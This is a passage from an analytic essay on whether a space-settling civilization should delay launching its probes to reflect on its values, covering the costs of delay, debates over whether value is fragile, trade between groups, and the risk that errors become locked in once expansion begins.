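In this imagined case, λ is one part in a billion a year, and h and δ are zero. Zero risk is an assumption, but *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why advanced civilizations might choose to lie dormant, gives some reason to think it could be roughly realistic. It argues that mature expanding civilizations have probably cut their existential risks to a minimum, and so would have little reason to discount the future strongly.

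Suppose the civilization's values would realise a tenth of attainable value today, and that with unlimited reflection they would approach a half. Each year of reflection closes 0.1% of the remaining gap, so

q(T) = 0.5 − 0.4 × exp(−0.001T).

In the first year q rises by 0.4%, four million times the yearly loss from delay. The yearly increase then shrinks, and after about 13,600 years it equals that loss, one part in a billion. That is the best time to launch. By then delay has reduced attainable value by about 1.4 parts in 100,000, and q is five times its initial level.

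| Launch after | q at launch | Lost to delay | q after subtracting the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.1 | nothing | 0.1 |
| 1,000 years | 0.353 | 0.0001% | 0.353 |
| 5,000 years | 0.497 | 0.0005% | 0.497 |
| 13,600 years | 0.5 | 0.0014% | 0.49999 |
| 1 million years | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.4995 |
| 100 million years | 0.5 | 10% | 0.45 |
| 1.6 billion years | 0.5 | 80% | 0.1 |

Leaving too early is a much worse mistake here than leaving too late. A civilization that launches after five thousand years loses about 0.5% of what it could have had, while one that waits a million years loses 0.1%. It would have to wait 1.6 billion years to lose as much as it would by leaving at once.

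The best wait isn't very sensitive to λ. It is about 15,200 years at Ord's rate for a lone civilization, and about 11,600 years if rivals are close enough to raise the loss to one part in 130 million a year. It also doesn't depend on large moral improvement. If reflection could never take q above 0.11, the best wait would still be about 11,400 years. The pace of improvement matters far more. If reflection closed only 0.01% of the gap each year, the best wait would be about 113,000 years.

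Danger during the wait also matters a great deal. If h is one in a million a year, a thousand times λ, the best wait in the original example drops to about 6,700 years. If h is one in a thousand, the best wait is only 470 years. Even then, under the rule, the civilization should accept a 37% chance of catastrophe to raise q from 0.1 to 0.25. Some people will take this as a reason to doubt expected value as a guide. Once h exceeds 0.4% a year, the civilization should leave immediately.

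It should also leave immediately if reflection doesn't improve its values. If q stays constant, q′ is zero, so any positive delay cost exceeds it and the best wait is zero. The same holds if q falls.

A civilization that waits can't know in advance how q will change. If 13,600 years of reflection could either raise q from 0.1 to 0.5 or leave it unchanged, a chance of about one in 300,000 that it rises would be enough to make up for the lost galaxies. But if reflection could also lower q, a 4% chance of it falling to zero would cancel a 1% chance of it rising to 0.5. Because the loss from delay is so small, a safe civilization's decision depends almost entirely on whether it can expect waiting to make values better or worse.

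### What the rule assumes

Both Ord's framework and the stopping rule assume that one can add up value across time. Ord notes that this fits the total view, critical-level views, some person-affecting views, and a view that averages wellbeing at each moment and then adds up the averages. It doesn't fit a view that averages wellbeing over everyone who will ever live, or one on which each extra life matters less the more lives there have already been. The framework also leaves out rights and rules that hold whatever the consequences. If the burrowers have a right not to be bred for mining, no amount of wellbeing elsewhere would make it permissible to send the plan as it stands.

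The rule multiplies q by the share of resources remaining, so it assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. It ignores the value the civilization creates at home during the wait, which is reasonable if that value is tiny compared with what settlers could create across billions of galaxies. It also requires q to be positive, since dividing by a negative q reverses the inequality.

The case for waiting is strongest if launch fixes the civilization's values for good. But settlers might keep reflecting after they left, at the same pace and with the same results. Probes bound for distant galaxies travel for millions or billions of years, so minds aboard that could keep thinking and revise the plan would close nearly all of the gap before they arrived. Waiting 13,600 years would then gain almost nothing at those destinations, and the civilization would still lose the 1.4 parts in 100,000.

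## How much a flawed future would lose: is value fragile or easily achieved?

The worked example of the stopping rule assumed that the civilization would have a value share of a tenth under its present values. People who write about the long-term future disagree about whether that number is far too high or far too low. If value is *fragile*, many things have to be right for a future to realise most of the possible value, so the mistake about the burrowers could alone lose most of it. A wide range of prosperous and free futures would come close to the best if value is *easily achieved*, and a fleet that left today might well found one of them.

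### Leaving out one thing that matters

The best-known argument for fragility is in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. He was concerned with powerful machines that have an incomplete copy of human values. One such mind wants nearly everything people want but never gets bored, so it finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that come with discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has found the perfect lover when nobody is there. A third values everything people do except conscious experience, and makes real discoveries that no one exists to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He argues that any one of these omissions would leave the future almost worthless, though he doesn't think this is true of every human value.

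These minds do so much damage because they are thorough. A person with a weak sense of boredom might do little harm, but a mind that turns whole galaxies into whatever scores highest on an incomplete list of values has no reason to leave room for the missing one.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Suppose U measures everything that really matters, and W is a stray extra goal that can never be worth more than one unit. A mind that maximises U + W will fall short of the best possible U by at most one unit, because W can't make up for a larger loss. Adding a minor false good therefore does little harm, but omitting a real good may do a lot. A reply to the essay points out that an omitted good may turn up anyway, just as people now produce plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to. Settlers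 whose plan never mentioned knowledge would still acquire a lot of it because they would need it for everything else, but they would have no such need for happy burrowers.

Yudkowsky warns about futures cut off from human values. The fleet's designers are ordinary members of their civilization who share its likes and dislikes, so they are unlikely to overlook a value such as avoiding boredom. The more worrying claim for them is that people with recognisably decent values could also lose most of what was attainable.

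### A wonderful future that falls short

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many of humanity's likely futures would be good enough if people made no more effort than today to bring about the very best outcomes. They call a future *near-best* if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and *mostly-great* if it has at least 50%. They measure value by comparing futures with gambles that risk extinction, so a mostly-great future is at least as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction.

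Their test case is a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or nearby, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

Most people would say that a common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the best possible future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi report the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is at least as good as a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, with painless extinction otherwise. Anyone who thinks value is fragile has to resist such intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that, on their view, one should prefer a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction over many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. They find this odd but conclude that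 the intuition against it is probably wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that common-sense utopia may look close to the best possible future partly because it is about the best we can imagine now. People often believe that their lives would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, then raise their expectations once they get it. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports a survey in which several hundred people rated descriptions of utopias, and no description averaged as high as 4 out of 5. That is only weak evidence for fragility, because a future could be excellent for its inhabitants without appealing to people who read about it today. A more worrying possibility is that people could be content with a mediocre future. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people may learn to engineer their own preferences and those of their children, and could make themselves content in this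 way. Their lack of complaints would then be little evidence that they had not missed something much better.

### Mistakes that nobody would notice

Common-sense utopia could go wrong in ways that leave everyone in it satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss four at length.

A civilization could have the wrong population ethics. On the total view, a small population living superb lives wastes nearly all the value its resources could have supported. On a view that gives some weight to average wellbeing, filling the same space with many modest lives might be a mistake. The length of lives matters too. A future of happy beings who each exist for a few minutes might be very good on the total view but worse than nothing on a critical-level view, because such a short life may not contain enough wellbeing to reach the critical level.

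Society might also make a mistake about the legal status of digital beings (minds that run on computers), which might vastly outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as software that someone owns, they may be much worse off than they could have been, and owning them might be wrong in itself, even if they enjoy their work. Giving them full rights is risky for a different reason: a population that can copy itself would soon hold most of the votes. On views that give special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile could then disappear.

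People could also misunderstand what makes a life go well. According to *hedonism*, wellbeing consists of good and bad conscious experiences. According to *preference-satisfactionism*, it consists of getting what one wants, while *objective list* theories add goods such as knowledge and friendship. The three views have the same implications for most practical questions today, because health and money help on all of them. Their implications would differ greatly for a civilization that could design new kinds of minds. If it filled its galaxies with machines in constant bliss, with no autonomy and nothing to strive for, the result would be close to ideal for a hedonist and almost worthless on an objective list theory. If it instead created lives full of achievement and friendship, a hedonist would regard most of that effort as waste.

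The last mistake is dividing up the galaxies badly. If they belong to whoever arrives first, a few ambitious groups may get nearly all of them. Equal shares would give many galaxies to people who have no use for them or who would use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want most of space left as a nature reserve, which would be an enormous loss in the view of anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock.

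Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that there is often no safe option. Even dropping the burrowers from the fleet's plan might lose a great deal of value, if a redesigned burrower could have a very good life. A society obsessed with avoiding moral error could also become so meddling and fearful that it stifled the freedom it needed to improve.

All this shows that large mistakes are possible, not that they are likely. To show that they are common, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to present-day examples. Opponents of abortion object to more than 70 million abortions a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and people who care about farmed animals see tens of billions of them living in misery. These views partly conflict, so they can't all be right, but if even one is, the world is making a severe moral mistake now and most people are comfortable living with it.

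### Multiplying the parts

One mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future if the future's value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose five things matter, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and a civilization scores 0.8 on each. The average of the scores is 0.8, but their product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten factors, the product is about 0.11. To reach 0.9 with ten factors, the civilization would need to score about 0.99 on each.

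The average score can therefore be misleading. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

They also consider the case where each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected product of N factors is then 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, this is about 0.03, while a future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the value of the best feasible future, the average future achieves about 6.5% of that value, and about one future in 65 is mostly-great.

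Some important goods do seem to multiply in this way. On the total view, the value of a settled region is roughly the amount of resources in use multiplied by the wellbeing that each unit supports, so a vast civilization of beings who feel nothing has no value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression. Such a life may be much closer in value to an average life than to an excellent one. It is less clear that freedom and diversity multiply. A galaxy of happy, free people who were all rather alike would lack something valuable, but few people would say it had lost almost all its value.

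Assuming the five factors are independent also lowers the result. A civilization wise enough to be right about wellbeing is probably more likely to be right about digital minds too. If the factors always rose and fell together, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out negative values, though a civilization could easily spread suffering. It also argues that with hundreds of factors the average future would have perhaps 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. The first objection is right, but the second needs correcting. The best feasible future is only a one-in-ten-thousand outcome, and with a hundred independent factors it would itself be very far from perfect. It would score about 10⁻²⁹ and the average future about 10⁻³⁰, so the average would still be roughly a tenth of the best. The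 model is more useful for showing how a handful of factors might interact than for estimating q.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't depend on any list of mistakes. They call a moral view *fussy* if, by its standards, mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, less than 1%) unless people make a serious effort to achieve them. An *easygoing* view counts a wide range of likely futures as mostly-great. They then go through the forms a view of value could take, looking for easygoing ones.

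On a *linear* view, such as the total view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, without limit. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. A mostly-great future has to use most of those galaxies and use them well. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it likely that the best uses are far better than nearly all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he would have made the trade. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

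MacAskill was more cautious about this step in *Beyond Existential Risk*, written with Assadi a few months later. As evidence against it, the paper cites the finding that perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests that extreme experiences may not be so extreme. In informal polls, people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi also warn against arguing that good uses of resources must be unlikely because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, since General Motors makes cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of matter are not cars. They are agnostic about whether the best use of resources is more than a thousand times better than the other likely ones.

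The waiting fleet's probes will settle every galaxy they can reach, so the civilization will meet the requirement for scale whenever it leaves. On a linear view, whether its future is mostly-great then depends almost entirely on how much better the best uses of those galaxies are than the planned ones, and this is the part of the argument with the weakest evidence.

The obvious way to avoid fussiness is to say that value has an upper limit, so that a civilization can get close to the maximum without using everything well. The details make this difficult. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilizations beyond our reach. Then humanity can only make a small difference to a very large total B. For a small addition x, any smooth function f satisfies

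f(B + x) ≈ f(B) + f′(B) × x,

which is linear in x. The view is therefore bounded in theory and fussy in practice.

An easygoing view has to apply the limit to the difference that humanity makes, and the limit has to be low. Let x be an amount of good, measured in common-sense utopias that each occupy a single star system, and let the value of that good be

v(x) = 1 − 2⁻ˣ.

One common-sense utopia has a value of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and seven together have a value of more than 0.99. A civilization that can reach 10²² stars can therefore waste nearly all of them and still come close to the maximum.

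The result also depends on how the view counts bad things. Suppose it applies the same function to goods and bads separately, then subtracts the value of the bads from the value of the goods. If a single star system out of 10²² is as bad as a common-sense utopia is good, the total is at most 1 − 0.5, so the future just fails to be mostly-great. On this view, wasted galaxies matter very little, but even a tiny proportion of suffering matters a great deal. Bads matter much less if the view subtracts them from the goods before applying the function. Even if 40% of the stars were bad and 60% good, the surplus would be so large that the value would still be almost exactly 1.

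Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this last kind of view is easygoing, but they think it has serious problems. Suppose that a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some larger number of happy ones, so that the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would raise the future's value from 0 to 0.5, which seems too large a gain for so small a change. Any view concerned with the difference humanity makes can also rank one option above another even if the second is at least as likely to bring the universe up to any given level of value. And if value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look preferable.

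The argument shows that it is hard to formulate an easygoing view that has no drawbacks. It doesn't show that such views are improbable, because the number of mathematical forms a view could take is weak evidence of which view is true. Fussy views have drawbacks too, since they imply that a tiny chance of the best future could be better than the certainty of common-sense utopia. The argument also doesn't cover views that treat some futures as incomparable, which many people may hold.

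### The case that most good futures are good enough

Bostrom's argument about the cost of delay assumed only that future people would be happy, or at least have lives worth living. A comment on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, gives a reason to accept this. If people can end their own lives, there should be few lives not worth living, except where someone deliberately creates suffering as a threat. This reasoning doesn't apply to the burrowers, who probably can't leave. Where it does apply, it implies that q is positive but not necessarily large, since galaxies full of lives barely worth living could have a value share of 0.01.

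Bostrom has since made the stronger suggestion that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible track over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of attainable value would go on to achieve 90%. They reply that an immortal dictator could discover what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing the arguments. Much therefore depends on whether people's values would converge as they reflect during the wait.

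Some liberals think that convergence isn't necessary, because abundance and the freedom to live as one wishes are basically enough. The last few centuries give this view some support, since the world became vastly richer although hardly anyone was aiming for that. Perhaps people who look after their own good will produce a near-best future in the same way. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, replies that people who pursue their own good have little reason to create additional happy lives, and may create bad ones if that is useful to them. In the waiting civilization, for example, the citizens are safe and free, but their freedom doesn't protect the burrowers they bred to do their mining, who are unable to use it.

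A related argument is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so even someone with only a weak wish to do good might spend most of an enormous fortune on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this will probably raise the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but they don't expect it to be decisive. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit, such as wanting to live for as long as possible or to have more galaxies than a rival.

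Another criticism concerns measuring a future as a fraction of the best possible one. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse himself worries that this sets the wrong mood, because a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value sounds barren even though all the joy in it would be real. A reader in the same discussion compares society to a ship that drifts through better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship than steer for a small island that it will probably miss. For the fleet, this would mean giving the settlers better institutions instead of spending ten thousand years searching for the perfect plan.

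However, the choice of yardstick doesn't affect the value of waiting, because the gain needed to break even is a proportion of the future's value. If better values would double that value measured against the best feasible future, they would also double it measured against common-sense utopia, as long as extinction stays at zero. Someone who would not call a wonderful future a failure can still ask whether ten thousand years of thought would make it 1% better.

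### Trade as a cushion against error

If groups with different values share the galaxies, no single mistake can ruin everything. Suppose value is linear in resources and a tenth of the galaxies go to people with exactly the right values. Then q is at least 0.1, provided the others do no net harm, and trade can raise it further.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future if value is fragile. If most people wanted a common-sense utopia and a minority held the total view, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies. Each group would get almost everything it wanted, because the majority's values can be satisfied with relatively few resources. Groups can also trade over how they use the same resources. For example, if hedonists want bliss and others care mainly about wisdom, they could agree to create beings who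 are both very blissful and very wise.

The minority who are uneasy about the burrowers could trade in this way before the fleet leaves. Suppose that giving every burrower a good life would take 1% of the mines' output. The majority don't object to happy burrowers but see no reason to give up that output for them. The minority could offer something in return, such as part of their own share of the galaxies, and the plan would improve without any wait. But people can only bargain over things that somebody already cares about. The minority also wanted time to look for questions nobody had thought to raise yet, and trade doesn't help with those.

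Trade works least well between groups that both want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Two groups that care about worship but follow different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If the correct view is linear, most of its supporters' competitors for distant galaxies may also want as many resources as possible, for incompatible purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if these supporters are one in N of the population, they might be about ten in N of those with roughly linear preferences.

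Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. Trade also fails if a small group holds all the power, or if a majority bans the things that a minority values most. If people can prevent threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views they consider, with linear views as the main exception.

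MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of the best feasible. His earlier estimate was below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after closer analysis. The current range is his judgement rather than the result of a calculation, but it suggests that the one-tenth in the worked example is at the optimistic end of what a leading defender of the fragility view believes.

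### How an easy view changes the case for waiting

Suppose value is not fragile, and the fleet's present values would realise 95% of attainable value. Waiting could then add at most the missing 5%, which would increase the value realised by 5.3%. If each year of delay loses one part in a billion, waiting ten thousand years loses one part in 100,000, about 5,000 times less than that maximum gain. Even if the civilization expected to close only a thousandth of the gap, the gain would be about five times the loss.

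The next table shows how this depends on q. The third column gives the minimum chance of a full correction (raising q to 1) needed to justify the wait, if q otherwise stays the same and waiting carries no risk. The last column gives the highest risk of catastrophe over the whole wait that would be worth accepting if a full correction were certain.

| q under present values | Largest possible proportional gain | Chance of full correction that repays 10,000 years | Acceptable risk of catastrophe |
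|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900% | 1 in 900,000 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 1 in 5,300 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

With no discounting, then, believing that value is easily achieved isn't enough to justify leaving now. One would also have to think that improvement is very unlikely or that waiting is dangerous, and danger is the more serious consideration. At a risk of one in a million a year, waiting ten thousand years carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. For waiting to be worth that risk, a civilization at 0.1 would need to expect only a very small improvement, but one at 0.95 would need to expect to close about a fifth of the remaining gap.

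The possibility that values get worse also matters more when q is high. If waiting could either raise q to 1 or reduce it to zero, a civilization at 0.95 should wait only if the good outcome is at least 19 times as likely as the bad one. A civilization at 0.1 could justify waiting even if the bad outcome were up to nine times as likely as the good one.

The reason for thinking q is high can also affect the cost of delay. If q is high because free people generally make good use of whatever they have, and value still grows in proportion to resources, losing a galaxy is as bad as before. If q is high because value levels off after a few star systems, giving up distant galaxies loses almost no value, and this view reduces the cost of delay far more than it reduces the benefit of waiting.

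A civilization may not know whether later generations will correct most mistakes through trade. Suppose there is an even chance that they will, giving a q of 0.95, and an even chance that they won't, giving a q of 0.001. Suppose also that waiting ten thousand years would double q in the bad case and leave it unchanged in the good one. The expected gain from waiting is 0.0005, about a hundred times the expected loss from delay. But nearly all of the expected value lies in the good case, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe during the wait would cancel almost all of the gain.

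## Why an error might become permanent once expansion begins

The case for waiting ten thousand years has so far mostly rested on the assumption that errors can't be corrected after launch. Whether they can depends on how a correction could reach the settlers and whether the settlers would act on it.

### Catching up with the fleet

A question from a settlement in the Andromeda galaxy would take 2.5 million years to reach home, and the answer would take just as long to get back. Ord calculates that a traveller who goes more than about 8.25 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never return or send a signal home. About seven-eighths of the galaxies in the affectable universe lie beyond that limit. But Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of round-trip messages before the expansion of space isolates them.

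A correction doesn't need a reply, though. Radio travels at least as fast as the probes, so a message sent from home ten thousand years after they leave arrives at most about ten thousand years after they do. (The gap is longer for the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space stretches it.) If the probes travel at 99% of light speed, the message overtakes them after 990,000 light years, before they reach Andromeda. Before breeding any burrowers, the settlers there could learn that burrowers suffer. Very distant settlements might need relay stations, since a signal may become too faint to detect after billions of light years.

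Sending a second fleet is harder. Suppose the first leaves at 95% of light speed and a corrected one follows a million years later at 99%. By the overtaking condition that Sandberg gives, the second fleet passes the first at a distance of

1,000,000 / (1/0.95 − 1/0.99) ≈ 23.5 million light years.

The first fleet reaches everything closer than the point where the second overtakes it, including Andromeda, before the second does. If the second fleet leaves only ten thousand years later, it overtakes the first after 235,000 light years and is first to reach Andromeda and everything beyond it. But no later fleet can overtake one that already travels as fast as possible, and the first fleet here nearly does.

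Launching slow probes on purpose, to keep the option of sending faster ones after a change of mind, would sacrifice too much time. Travelling at 95% of light speed instead of 99% delays arrival at a galaxy a billion light years away by 42.5 million years, whereas waiting at home for ten thousand years delays it by only that long. The civilization could send a correction with much less sacrifice by message, provided that the settlers act on it.

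### Values that outlast the people who chose them

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill gives reasons why an error might become permanent. In the past, people who wanted to control the future died, couldn't choose what their children would value, and couldn't build institutions that would faithfully pursue their goals after their deaths. Advanced technology could remove all of these limits. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely.

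Even rulers who died could design successors who shared their views. MacAskill mentions a view associated with the physicist Max Planck, that science advances mainly because older generations die and newer ones hold better theories. If moral progress works the same way, a civilization could end it unintentionally, even without a dictator, by designing its children to share its moral outlook. People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot, for instance, could choose a faith that no evidence could shake.

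The fleet would do some of this by default, because each probe builds a society from a plan that determines what the first settlers care about. Designers who see nothing wrong with breeding burrowers have no particular reason to create settlers who object to it. The settlers might then understand a message from home and still not be moved by it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, could also make institutions far more durable. MacAskill summarises an argument for this from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and build police and military machines that obey it. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it could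 reload the original to check that their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If every probe carried such a copy, each settlement could keep to the original plan without any contact with home.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of society locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out. A locked-in feature may still be possible to change. MacAskill thinks that in some of the central cases, people in power could change their views but never will. An example would be settlers who could free the burrowers at any time but predictably never do.

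A regime can also gain the means to last forever after it takes power. MacAskill describes leaders who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. If they have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, their chance of lasting a billion years is about 6%, because periods that keep doubling reach a billion years after only about 27 of them. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, they have an 81% chance of never losing power. A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of collapse falls faster than 1/t, where t is the time since it began.

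New inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals have brought down many past regimes. MacAskill expects these dangers to fade for a civilization that has already discovered almost everything it can and has no serious competitors. A settlement alone in its own galaxy would be especially safe from rivals, because its nearest neighbours would be millions of light years away.

### Whoever arrives first

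Outsiders might try to impose a correction by force, but MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to move resources across many light years, and the defender would probably see them coming. The defender could keep its assets moving unpredictably, or surround the system with dust that would be devastating to anything arriving near the speed of light.

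A defender could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. Sandberg argues that a civilization able to turn matter into energy could burn its resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss. He makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. Losing the mines might not deter people who came to free the burrowers, for example, but they would still have to win.

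If defence is this strong, whoever does best in the first division of the galaxies, whether by arriving first or by winning an auction, could keep that advantage indefinitely. Owners could later trade or give away galaxies, but the first division would determine what each had to offer. MacAskill adds that fixed borders alone don't amount to lock-in, since ideas can spread across them.

MacAskill describes small craft that carry an AGI and microscopic robots, build an industrial base on arrival, and construct radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A fleet of these craft could leave today with orders to claim each galaxy but populate none until it hears from home. The civilization could then spend ten thousand years thinking about its values and lose hardly any galaxies.

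If the probes obeyed messages sent after launch, whoever controlled the transmitter would control billions of galaxies. A faction that seized it could send out its own plan, and the probes would carry it out. Designers could prevent this by making the probes ignore later messages, but then they would ignore corrections too. Requiring many independent groups to approve any instruction would reduce the danger, but it would also let each group block a good correction.

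### Grounds for doubting permanence

The economist Robin Hanson, who led the work on grabby civilizations, is unconvinced by the argument for lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he objects that lock-in requires a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere. He thinks the only scenario that comes close is a single AI very rapidly outstripping everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that. Even then, he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so the result wouldn't last forever. His first objection is weaker in the case of the waiting fleet, because a civilization that decides as one body already meets much of this requirement. Even if his second is right, a billion years of error would be a very large loss, and the aliens might not care about burrowers either.

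Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. He describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller treatment.

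History gives little direct support for permanence. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. The liberal values in the US Constitution have lasted about 250 years in a modified form, but that is a very short time compared with the life of a galaxy. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves wildly and still ends up in one slot. This is a fair answer to the claim that past change proves change will continue, but it doesn't show that values will settle, and the mechanisms that are supposed to make them settle have no track record.

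Settlers' values might also drift without anyone deciding to change them. Ord warns that over billions of years they could change so much that the civilization's original aims fail, and he finds it unclear whether this would generally be for the best or the worst. Once galaxies are isolated, values could change differently in each one. Drift makes it less likely that every settlement will repeat the same mistake forever, but it corrects the mistake only where values improve, so some settlements might free their burrowers while others adopt worse practices.

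### Lock-in without leaving home

Most of these mechanisms don't require space travel. MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. If he is right, much of the outcome may be settled before expansion into space begins.

The EA Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that one group could gain control of the long-term future by dominating the Earth, then the Sun's energy, then the galaxy, and that the first two opportunities matter most. It focuses on a swarm of solar collectors that uses its own power to build more collectors. In its example, one group starts such a swarm with $500 million, and a rival that notices four years later would need to invest $40 billion to catch up. One reader doubts such a gap would open, since no group with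 the technology would want to wait even a year before using it. If a gap did open, any later reflection would take place under the winner's values.

Waiting could also make an error permanent, even in a civilization that has no factions today. Preventing expansion for ten thousand years requires an authority that can stop anyone from leaving, and such an authority could also halt the debate about values that it was meant to protect.

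### How likely correction would have to be

Let ρ be the expected share of the value error that settlers would put right after an immediate launch. The lasting loss is then

(1 − ρ) × value error.

A late correction counts only partly toward ρ. If the settlers were certain to correct the error, but only after using a tenth of their resources, ρ would be 0.9.

Write q₀ for the value share under the present plan and q₁ for the share after a successful wait, so that the value error is q₁ − q₀. Launching now yields q₁ − (1 − ρ)(q₁ − q₀). Waiting yields q₁(1 − L), where L is the fraction of value lost through the wait. Waiting is therefore better as long as

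ρ < 1 − L × q₁ / (q₁ − q₀).

For a lone civilization at Ord's rate, L is two in a million for a ten-thousand-year wait. If rivals are 0.4 billion light years apart, L is about 75 in a million. Any risk of catastrophe that launching would have avoided adds to L. The table shows how high ρ must be before waiting is no longer worthwhile.

| Value share now and after waiting | Alone and safe | Rivals 0.4 billion light years apart | Alone, with a 1% risk of catastrophe |
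|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 99.9998% | 99.99% | 98.75% |
| 0.1 and 0.11 | 99.998% | 99.92% | 89% |
| 0.95 and 1 | 99.996% | 99.85% | 80% |
| 0.95 and 0.951 | 99.8% | 93% | waiting never pays |

In the first row, a safe civilization should launch now only if it expects less than one part in 400,000 of the error to last. That much confidence about settlers in billions of galaxies seems hard to justify, even if the probes had orders to wait for instructions. With a 1% risk of catastrophe, the required values of ρ are still high, but someone who expects settlers to keep reflecting could reasonably believe the settlers would meet some of them.

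These thresholds apply when waiting is certain to correct the error. If waiting has only a 1% chance of correcting it, and settlers who leave afterwards are as likely to correct it as those who leave today, the threshold in the top left corner falls only to 99.975%.

The result changes much more if waiting makes the eventual settlers less open to correction. Suppose that settlers who left today would have a 50% chance of correcting the error. A wait with a 1% chance of correcting it first would raise the overall chance of correction by half a percentage point. But if ten thousand years under a single authority reduced the settlers' own chance from 50% to 49%, that reduction would lower the overall chance by about one percentage point, twice the gain.

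## Futures worse than nothing

Settlers who never correct their mistakes might waste the galaxies they reach, which would leave the value share q at zero. They might also make q negative, meaning it would have been better if the fleet had never left. This would happen if the burrowers suffer all their lives and the settlers breed so many that this misery outweighs everything good in the new settlements.

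A value error can make the outcome worse than nothing, but delay alone can't. A civilization that waits loses a fraction of the value its expansion would have brought, and even if it waits forever, it loses no more than all of that value.

### A one-in-ten chance of disaster

Suppose that under its present values the fleet has a 60% chance of creating a future worth 0.3, a 10% chance of creating one worth −1, and a 30% chance of creating nothing of value. Then

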